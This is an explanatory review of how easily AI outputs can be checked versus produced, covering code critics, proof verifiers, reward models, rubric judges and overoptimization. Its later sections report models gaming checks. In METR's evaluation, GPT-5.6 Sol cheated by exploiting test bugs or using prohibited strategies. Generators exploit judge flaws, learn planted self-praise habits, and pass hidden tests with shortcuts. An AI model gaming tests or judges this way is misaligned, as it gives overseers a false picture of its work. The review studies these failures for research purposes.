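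Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. These results compare critics with human reviewers. They don't measure the gap, which is how much better a program someone would get by using the critiques to choose among several.

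Imaginary bugs waste time outside experiments as well. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), describes how Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, closed a scheme that paid people for reporting security flaws because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. Stenberg also says that skilled people using AI tools have found serious flaws that no earlier tool had found. Even though a correct report may be easy to confirm, maintainers also have to deal with the incorrect ones.

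The review describes current models as reliable at writing code but weak at detecting faults in it. If so, the large gap between producing and checking code comes mainly from the ability to run programs, and a model that can only read a program may have little advantage over the model that wrote it.

### Final answers and informal proofs

Mathematical answers also vary in how easy they are to check without an answer key. A verifier can easily check an indefinite integral by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge while training another model on about 9,000 practice problems, generated as variants of questions from a university integration contest. GPT-4o scored 42% on the contest itself, but training on its verdicts raised the other model's score from 50% to 67%.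 Most math competition answers can't be checked by such a simple reverse operation.

In a proof, the reasoning is the answer, so a verifier has to examine every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models do this, using 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions. Most of the problems ask for more than a short answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them.

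Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, using the official solutions for reference. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but completed only 4 of its 72 solutions without an error.

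Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share on which its verdict matched the experts' labels (the verification rate). For all three models, the verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers conclude that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

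The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A verifier that marks every step as correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. If it also catches even a few errors, its verification rate will usually be higher than the solve rate. For example, the scores of Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only 10% of incorrect ones. It would still match the experts on about 61% of all steps, although only 58% were correct.

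The benchmark's other results give a better picture of the verifiers. GPT-5 had the best balanced accuracy, at 86.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps a verifier accepts and the share of incorrect steps it rejects. When asked for the first mistake in a solution, GPT-5 scored 70.6%. Finding the first mistake is harder than judging each step, because a verifier that has found it can mark the steps that depend on it as wrong without finding another mistake.

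Weaker models accepted nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it only at a single point. An open model accepted the step, while the human expert saw that the general claim didn't follow. More reasoning helped verifiers avoid such mistakes, but a majority vote over many quick verdicts did not.

As in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions. The benchmark contains at most one solution to each problem from each model, so it can't show how much accuracy would improve if the verifier chose among several solutions. It shows that good verifiers of informal proofs existed by 2025, though newer models may instead err by rejecting correct work.

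### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker such as Lean confirms the steps of a formal proof, so nobody has to judge them. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. A model can therefore keep trying for as long as its budget allows, without the risk of a wrong answer passing, which limits repeated sampling with unit tests.

A proof checker's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so it is a theorem that n − (n + 1) equals 0 for every natural number n, although the difference is −1 in ordinary arithmetic. An author who forgets this convention could obtain a valid proof of the wrong claim. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them.

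A proof checker can't detect when a formal statement fails to express the intended question, because the intended meaning isn't part of its input. Someone has to compare the statement, including the definitions it uses, with the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. But if the definitions are new or complicated, understanding the statement may require an expert.

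Tests and formal statements can both fail to match what was intended. The tests for SymPy required more than the task described, and a badly formalised theorem can be weaker than its author meant it to be. But a proof checker covers every case within the formal statement, while a test suite covers only the inputs someone chose.

When the main theorem of a mathematics paper has a formal proof, readers can focus on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Otherwise they have to check the argument itself and face the difficulties that Hard2Verify measured. In both cases, mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is new and whether it is worth knowing.

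### Tools that only the verifier has

Simonds and colleagues point out that developers can widen the gap by giving the verifier tools that the generator lacks. For example, the verifier might run code to check an answer that the generator had to reach by reasoning alone, or test a prediction in a physics simulator.

Giving the verifier a tool that the generator lacks can raise accuracy, but it changes what the gap means. Suppose a model multiplies two large numbers correctly 30% of the time without a calculator. If it makes five independent attempts and a verifier with a calculator selects a correct one whenever there is one, accuracy rises to 83%, a gap of 53 points. If the generator has the calculator too, it is always right and the gap is zero. The 53 points come from giving only the verifier a calculator, since checking a product here is no easier than computing it.

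A supervisor may have information that the system it oversees lacks, such as private records or confidential tests. But a more capable system can usually run the same programs and proof checkers as its supervisor. To find out whether checking is easier in itself, an experiment has to give both sides the same tools, or measure the gap with and without them.

The 40-point gap on SWE-bench Lite depends on the verifier having tests that the model writing the programs couldn't see. Developers who had already fixed each issue supplied those tests. For a new issue, they don't exist yet, so the verifier would have to write its own. The checking programs that models wrote for *VerifierBench* often rejected valid solutions.

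## Summaries, fiction and health advice scored by a judge

Summaries have no answer key, so researchers can measure a gap against someone's judgement, as OpenAI did with its labelers in 2022, or infer one from another effect. Swamy and colleagues inferred it by training models to summarize with and without a separate verifier, then changing the task in two ways that should remove any advantage of having one.

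### Training with and without a reward model

The models came from Pythia, an open family released in 2023, and the task was to write short summaries of forum posts. The training data consisted of pairs of summaries, each marked with the one people preferred.

The first method trained the summarizer directly on those pairs with an algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO). The second method used the same pairs to train a reward model. The summarizer then wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the summarizer trained on the best and worst of the 25, again with DPO.

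Both methods started from the same model and used the same settings, and the reward model was a copy of the starting model with one extra layer. The theorem about matching classes predicts a tie under roughly these conditions. Instead, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. The lead stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the preference data.

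GPT-4o might have scored these summaries higher only because of the style that this kind of training produces. To check, Swamy and colleagues also calculated how well the models fitted the recorded human preferences, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. By that measure too, a round of training on fresh summaries improved a model that had already been trained directly on the pairs. Extra data doesn't seem to explain the result either, since nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage made almost no difference.

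In best-of-N selection, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

On school mathematics, by contrast, Song and colleagues found that larger verifiers produced much larger gaps. Those verifiers used their existing knowledge, whereas the reward models for summaries were all trained on the same human preferences. Perhaps a larger reward model brought no gain because the preference data limited what it could learn, or because GPT-4o could not detect the improvement.

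One result shows the ordinary gap between producing and checking. A model trained with DPO can also score summaries by the probabilities it assigns to them. When the researchers used those scores to choose among the model's own summaries, its win rate rose. A separate reward model chose better still, even though it had learned from the same preference pairs.

### Two ways to remove the gap

If the second method works because summaries are easier to judge than to write, its advantage should disappear on a task where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to build such a task in two ways.

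They first made writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words. To choose the first word of a long summary, a model needs some estimate of how good the summaries that begin with that word will be, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished text. This difference disappears for a one-word summary, because the model can score every possible word and write the best one. Two-word summaries are close to that case, and training on fresh summaries improved their win rate by about 1 point at most.

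The second change made judging harder. The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. To predict this score exactly, a verifier would have to know each post's reference summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Training on fresh summaries did not improve the models' scores. The models hadn't reached the highest possible score, since another pass through the original pairs still raised their scores slightly.

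Both outcomes match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries probably differ less in quality than full ones. The gap is the difference in quality multiplied by the judge's skill, so it would shrink even if the judge were just as skilled. The two-word experiment also had no human preferences to learn from, so GPT-4o wrote the pairs, ranked them and judged the results.

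With ROUGE-L, the reward model was given the post but not the reference summary, so it was unlikely to learn to predict the score accurately. An inaccurate reward model would be a poor guide no matter how hard the summaries were to write.

The evidence for a gap on ordinary summaries is therefore indirect. In the experiments, a reward model helps on ordinary summaries and stops helping when the researchers change the task in ways that should close the gap. The experiments don't measure how much a verifier would improve the summary an average user gets. Still, varying the gap within a single domain, as few other studies do, avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between, say, addition and summaries.

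### Choosing among a model's own stories

Motwani and colleagues measured the gap on short fiction more directly, using two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, a model wrote N stories, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. Eight stories require 28 comparisons. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five held-out stories for the same prompt, and its judgments served as the ground truth.

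A story picked at random would win half of these comparisons. The chosen stories won more than half from N = 2 onwards, and their win rate rose with N for both models. The 8-billion model had the higher win rate at every N.

Any verifier that is better than chance would produce some of the rise with N, because a larger set is more likely to contain an exceptionally good story. If the comparison story is a fresh draw from the same model and no two stories tie, a perfect verifier wins N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 67% with two stories and 89% with eight. The rise still shows that the models' choices hadn't begun to get worse at the values of N tested, whereas critique-based choices may have in OpenAI's 2022 study.

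The comparison between the two sizes is harder to interpret. Each model judged its own stories, so the larger model's advantage could come from more varied stories, better judgement, or preferences closer to GPT-5.2's. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

This trend also differs somewhat from the one in school mathematics, where the plain gap stopped growing once models made few mistakes. A win rate against a model's own ordinary stories isn't limited in this way, however good the stories become.

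### From choosing stories to writing better ones

A model that can choose its better stories might also learn from its choices. Motwani and colleagues derive how much it should gain in an idealized case. Let R(y) be the judge's probability of preferring story y to another story by the same model. A training step multiplies the probability of each story by exp(β·R(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then:

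1. The average quality of the stories changes by about β times the covariance between quality and R.
2. R averages one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser.
3. Averaging over both orders of each pair shows that the covariance is half the best-of-2 gap.

change in average quality ≈ (β/2) × gap

In the earlier example of a judge who picks the better of two stories 60% of the time, the gap was 0.02. A step with β = 0.1 would raise average quality by only 0.001. Training therefore needs many steps, and quality rises only while the gap stays positive. The gap becomes negative if training produces stories that score well because of the judge's mistakes.

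Their training method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is meant to keep the gap positive by changing the judge's criteria. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The researchers add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest.

They chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria. The models kept improving on the chosen criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

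The usual alternative gives each story an absolute score on a complete, fixed rubric. With that method, Qwen3-4B's win rate against its untrained version levelled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps, while the training reward kept rising. With Rubric Curriculum RL, the win rate was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 75%.

The new method both adds criteria in stages and replaces absolute scores with comparisons, so the table separates the effects of these two changes. FictionBench is a set of story prompts, and GPT-5.2 judges the responses. HealthBench is a set of health conversations, and each conversation has its own rubric. The consensus part of HealthBench uses only criteria that several medical professionals validated.

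| Training method for Qwen3-4B | FictionBench: win rate against untrained model | HealthBench: gain in score | HealthBench consensus part: gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not given | not given |
| Criteria in stages, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria in stages, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

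On fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of scoring them, while on health questions most came from adding the criteria in stages. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can give a meaningful score for whether a reply lists all the side effects of a treatment, but "a clear plot structure" is easier to assess by comparing stories. If they are right, health advice falls between mathematics and fiction in how easily it can be checked, even though no program can mark it.

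The health results are also weaker evidence about quality than they look. The researchers built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the training rewarded much of what the benchmark measures. The results don't show how well the original model could choose among its own health answers, because the gains came from training and the best-of-N experiment covered only fiction.

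Training on a separate rubric for every conversation raised the full score by 13.5%, almost as much as the general criteria did, but raised the consensus score by only 10.5%.

### When one model scores another

The best-of-N experiment treats GPT-5.2's verdicts as correct, so a bias that GPT-5.2 shares with Qwen3 can produce a gap by itself. Suppose readers don't care how ornate a story is, but each model independently picks the more ornate of two stories 80% of the time. The models would then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and Qwen3 would be scored as correct on those pairs.

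Raising N doesn't help rule this out, because choosing from more stories would yield more ornate ones, and the measured gap would grow just as it would if the judgement were sound. The larger model could also have the larger gap simply because its preferences are closer to GPT-5.2's.

Using several judges is a partial test. On another set of writing prompts, three models compared stories from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B. The trained version won 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Claude scored the stories against a rubric instead of comparing them, the trained version scored slightly lower than the untrained one, at 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8.

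Agreement between models from different companies is still not independent confirmation, since they may share literary tastes just as they share some factual errors.

The human evaluation is better evidence. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, shown in no fixed order, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Assuming they had to choose one story from each pair, two annotators agreed on average about 81% of the time, compared with the 58% expected if they had chosen independently at the same overall rate.

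This makes it hard to attribute the training gains to a preference that only models share. In the idealized formula, quality as the annotators see it can rise only if the original model's verdicts tracked their preferences during at least part of the training. However, the researchers wrote the rubric that specified what the model should look for, so the verifier was the model together with a list of human criteria.

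The annotators compared stories from trained and untrained models, so they didn't check the choices in the best-of-N experiment. Their overall verdict was close to GPT-5.2's, but they may have preferred different stories. Two judges who each prefer the trained model's story 70% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would agree on only 58% of pairs. A direct test would show people two stories by the same model and check whether they prefer the one the model chose.

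Even that test would have a ceiling, because people disagree about fiction. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which expert judges of creative writing agreed with a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts choose between two stories that are equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs. The labelers in OpenAI's 2022 study agreed slightly less often on summaries.

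### Judges that prefer model prose to expert prose

Model judges can also disagree with experts in a consistent direction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from each of a set of high-quality academic papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged whether the original or the replacement was better, seeing each pair in both orders.

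The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 helped design, the model's section scored higher every time.

Some of this preference comes from the rubrics, which tended to list the claims, methods and results of the whole paper and reward a section for covering them. A model scored well if it restated the entire paper in its conclusion, while a human author who had deliberately left most of it out lost marks. Without a word limit, models also wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores.

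Li and colleagues then had a model rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics until published sections scored higher than generated ones. On papers not used in the rewriting, the average score of published sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for generated sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded concision and good judgment about what belongs in the section.

This reversal doesn't prove that the first judges were wrong, because the researchers assumed that the published sections were better and looked for rubrics that scored them higher. Some readers might prefer the model's versions, and the researchers didn't ask independent experts to compare them with the originals.

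They do offer some support for the assumption. The learned rubrics scored human writing above GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality papers and 0.37 for poor ones. Rubrics that had only learned to recognize human authorship would be less likely to produce this order.

The researchers also used learned rubrics to train a model, then compared its work with the untrained version's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers and in 19 of 20 on stories. Both tests were small, the researchers had a stake in the result, and neither test compared the model with a human expert.

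A good rubric also needs a capable judge. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B preferred model-written stories and encyclopedia articles to expert ones, while stronger judges using the same rubrics preferred the human writing.

A judge that undervalues every expert author can still rank a model's drafts correctly, and best-of-N compares only drafts by the same model. A preference for model prose over expert prose distorts the gap when the drafts differ in the qualities that the judge misjudges. If one draft of a conclusion is selective and another restates the whole paper, a judge with the standard rubric will tend to choose the restatement. A second model with the same preference will then confirm that choice, and the experiment will show a positive gap where an expert would see a negative one.

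Motwani and colleagues guard against this in fiction by using human annotators. When only a model scores the best-of-N choices, the size of the gap is uncertain, and its sign may be too.

### One selection rule on both kinds of task

Most comparisons between checkable and open-ended tasks use different verifiers for each. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, applied a single rule to both. A program measures the model's certainty during the writing of each answer and selects the answer with the highest certainty, without using a model as a judge.

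The rule measures uncertainty by entropy. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the entropy is −Σ p log p over those probabilities. It is about 0.06 if one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, and about 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. The rule takes the median entropy over the last part of each answer, where the conclusion usually is, and picks the answer with the lowest median.

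On seven sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, the entropy rule raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 38.8% to 44.1%. A perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers would have reached 66.8%. Choosing the most common answer did slightly better than the entropy rule, at 46.0%, but that method can't work on open-ended tasks, where no two answers are the same.

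On 100 difficult health advice conversations from HealthBench, the answers chosen by the rule scored 1.5% lower than the average answer. Giannone and colleagues explain that the most confident reply doesn't necessarily cover everything in the rubric.

That explanation makes sense. When a model is uncertain near the end of a mathematics problem, its reasoning often has not settled on one answer. In a health reply, the model may be confident in what it wrote but still leave out a warning or fail to ask about a symptom, and its confidence would not reveal the omission.

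The result is weak evidence for a general difference between the two tasks. A drop of 1.5% on 100 conversations could easily be noise. The health experiment also used a different generator, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's medical model MedGemma, and a larger MedGemma model as the judge, so the change in results could come from the generator or the judge instead of the task.

Entropy improved health answers when used to guide the writing, but not when used to choose among finished replies. In the writing experiment, Giannone and colleagues ran 16 partial answers side by side and periodically replaced uncertain ones with copies of more certain ones. This raised the average HealthBench score by 8.7%, with larger gains on conversations that required the model to interpret health data or ask for missing context.

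## What happens when models are optimized against a check or a judge

In many measurements of the gap, the verifier chooses among only a few answers, usually two in the 2022 study of summaries. Developers depend on the verifier much more when they train a model on its scores or keep the best of thousands of answers. The verifier then has to judge answers that a small sample would rarely contain, and some of those may score well only because it misjudges them.

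### A verifier with harmless errors

A simple model shows what heavier selection would gain if a verifier's errors were just noise. Suppose that, across a generator's answers to a prompt, true quality G and the verifier's score P are jointly normal (a scatter plot of the two would form an oval cloud), each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, r, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive the gain from best-of-N as follows:

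1. Quality splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't: G = rP + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of P.
2. The verifier keeps the answer with the highest P. This choice ignores Z, so the chosen answer's Z still averages zero.
3. The chosen answer's average quality is therefore r times its average score, which is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

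expected gain = r × E[maximum of N draws]

The expected maximum is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. With r = 0.5, best-of-N gains about 0.28, 0.77 and 1.25 standard deviations, half of what a perfect verifier gives. More sampling can make up the difference, but the number of extra answers required rises steeply. With this verifier, it takes about five answers to match a perfect verifier with two, and nearly 600 to match one with ten.

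Quality never falls in this model because an answer with a higher score is better on average, however extreme the score. As long as r is positive, a gap measured with two answers keeps growing as N increases.

Reddy and Karmakar predicted that they could also use the correlation to estimate how well real verifiers perform, but their tests contradicted this. In a simulated programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 chose programs from 4,096 candidates that earned only 32% as much as a perfect verifier's choices. Language models that judged code without running it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, yet their choices from 32 candidates earned 74% as much as a perfect verifier's. Best-of-N depends on how a verifier ranks the few answers at the top, but the correlation mostly reflects how it ranks the rest.

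### How selection can lower quality

Quality can fall if the judge occasionally makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a version of this for judges whose score is true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are rare but not vanishingly rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with answers hardly better than before. Raising the score keeps improving the answers when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality.

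Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that gets it the top score regardless of quality. If any of the N sampled answers has this feature, the judge picks it and the gain is zero, because these answers are of average quality. The expected gain is therefore 0.999^N times the expected maximum. The table compares this judge with the other two, in standard deviations.

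| Answers sampled | Perfect verifier | Verifier with r = 0.5 | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 1.84 | 0.02 |

The judge with the blind spot would be hard to distinguish from a perfect one in an experiment with ten answers per prompt. With 1,000 answers, it does worse than the noisy verifier, and with 5,000 it is almost useless. If the answers in the blind spot were worse than average, quality would end up lower than it started.

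Best-of-N can only choose from answers the generator already writes, but training changes what the generator writes, so a rare flaw that the check or judge misses can become common. If each round of training doubled the share of answers with such a flaw, nine rounds would take it from one in 1,000 to more than half.

### Reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels. They then optimized a GPT-3-style model against the small reward models and scored its outputs with the large one.

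As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. This happened with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, a short formula fitted the large model's score:

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the generator's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with N, a gain that peaked at 100 answers would not disappear until about five million. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each step starts where the last one ended.

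Larger reward models and more preference data led to better results. A larger generator gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

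The ground truth came from a model, as with GPT-5.2's verdicts on stories, so people might not see the same decline. People may also have their own blind spots, which this design cannot detect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theoretical version of this law, doubling the gain could require increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to a trillion. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either fit, the returns from more data diminish quickly.

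### Rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study at Scale AI, applied a similar design to rubrics. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One model judged the answers during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

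When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, much as Motwani and colleagues found with fixed rubrics for stories. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked which criteria the judge had newly credited. The share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

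GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, held up better. The panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the criteria this judge newly credited on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. This suggests that not every model judge breaks down under training, although the researchers ran each setting only once.

The stronger judge didn't make up for weaknesses in the rubrics. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, which a model can often achieve by writing more.

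HealthBench scores did not reflect this problem. They kept rising throughout training with the stronger judge, but HealthBench also relies on rubrics that mostly reward inclusion. The judges that ruled against the trained model were also models, so people might disagree with them.

### Checks and judges on the same problems

These experiments have no automatic check to compare against. In mathematics, researchers can train models on the same problems using either a program or a model to compare each answer with the answer key.

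*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that programs for checking mathematical answers often rejected correct ones, especially from stronger generators. Model judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but could be worse to train against, because generators learned to exploit them, which raised the training score without a matching improvement in mathematics.

A verifier that rejects right answers slows learning, while one that accepts wrong answers rewards the generator for giving them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. By contrast, a reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

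Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's flaws a generator will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges and used a hidden program to detect when it was rewarded for wrong answers. For each known flaw, they multiplied how often the model produced answers that could exploit it by how often the judge accepted those answers, with both rates measured before training. Each training step used 256 answers. If 2% of them could exploit a flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the model gets about three undeserved rewards per step.

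The model exploited a judge in 12 of 36 runs, starting each time with the flaw that had the highest product. On hard problems, it exploited one judge in all three runs but a less accurate judge in only one of three. Accuracy on ordinary answers again did not predict which judge was safer.

All 12 cases were on hard problems, where an undeserved reward may be the only one in a group of answers and so have more influence on training. If this holds more widely, judges are least reliable as training targets on the problems where a supervisor most needs help. However, Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce the flawed answers. Without that step, the model almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how exploitation begins than of how common it is.

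A model can be a better verifier than a program. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), using a strong model for this becomes very important when answers are hard to compare by rule.

Reddy and Karmakar compared judges that only read programs with tests that ran them. The weaker judge's picks scored 84% as high as the tests' picks when there were two programs to choose from, and 73% as high when there were 32. A stronger judge went from 86% to 82%, a change small enough to be chance. The experiment used only 60 problems, and the tests also supplied the ground truth, so selection by the tests was perfect by definition.

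### Cheating on automatic checks

METR (2026) encountered the limits of automatic checks in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

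METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The estimate changed enormously with the way METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
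| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

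METR had to judge whether the model had passed legitimately, because the tests could only determine whether an attempt passed. Checking the task therefore depended partly on judgment, even though it had an automatic check. Anyone who measured the gap with those tests alone would count successful cheating as an improvement in quality.

### Finding and repairing the flaws

When a model exploits a test, people can usually examine the program that passed, find an input on which it fails, and add that input to the suite. Xiaomi's report on its model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a systematic version of this, in which an AI agent searched the training environments for ways to cheat and the developers repeated the process until it found no more. The search uncovered many exploits that the developers had not noticed during training, though a more capable model might still find others.

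Repairs to tests can also introduce new errors. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that models wrote as repairs failed on the known correct solution. A model judge also claimed that certain new tests would reject a wrong program and accept the correct one. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that running the test could settle. Running the tests exposed these mistakes without relying on the judge.

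Some cheating is hard to detect even in code. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found that the best model they tried detected 45% of cases when shown attempts one at a time and 63% when it could compare them. Hidden tests help, but *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which a coding agent's shortcut passed them too.

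When a model is optimized against a judge, developers may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that they can't observe true quality, that a judge's biases overlap, and that nobody knows when exploitation began. So they planted a bias by giving the generator a bonus for a particular habit, such as praising its own answer, and separately tracked the judge's score without the bonus.

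In six of eight settings, the generator learned the habit while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It didn't appear in the other two settings, though Wang and colleagues suspect that longer training might have produced it.

In one training run with a bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. A developer who saw only the training reward would have thought the model was improving. Outside an experiment like this, developers have no separate score without the bias to compare with the reward.

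Developers can still inspect and repair parts of a judge. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, presents a method for fixing defects in rubrics before training starts. Confirming that a repair works on new answers is difficult. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge on a small sample until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement on the full set was only 51.9%. A new test that rejects a wrong program will normally keep rejecting it, whereas new instructions for a judge can also change its verdicts on answers that nobody has rechecked.

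## Experiments on transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

Developers could rely less on fallible judges if training against automatic checks also improved models on open-ended tasks. People who expect this may mean any of three things:

- Training on checkable tasks makes a model better at producing open-ended answers.
- Training on checkable tasks makes a model better at judging open-ended answers.
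- The gap changes with model size in the same way on both kinds of task.

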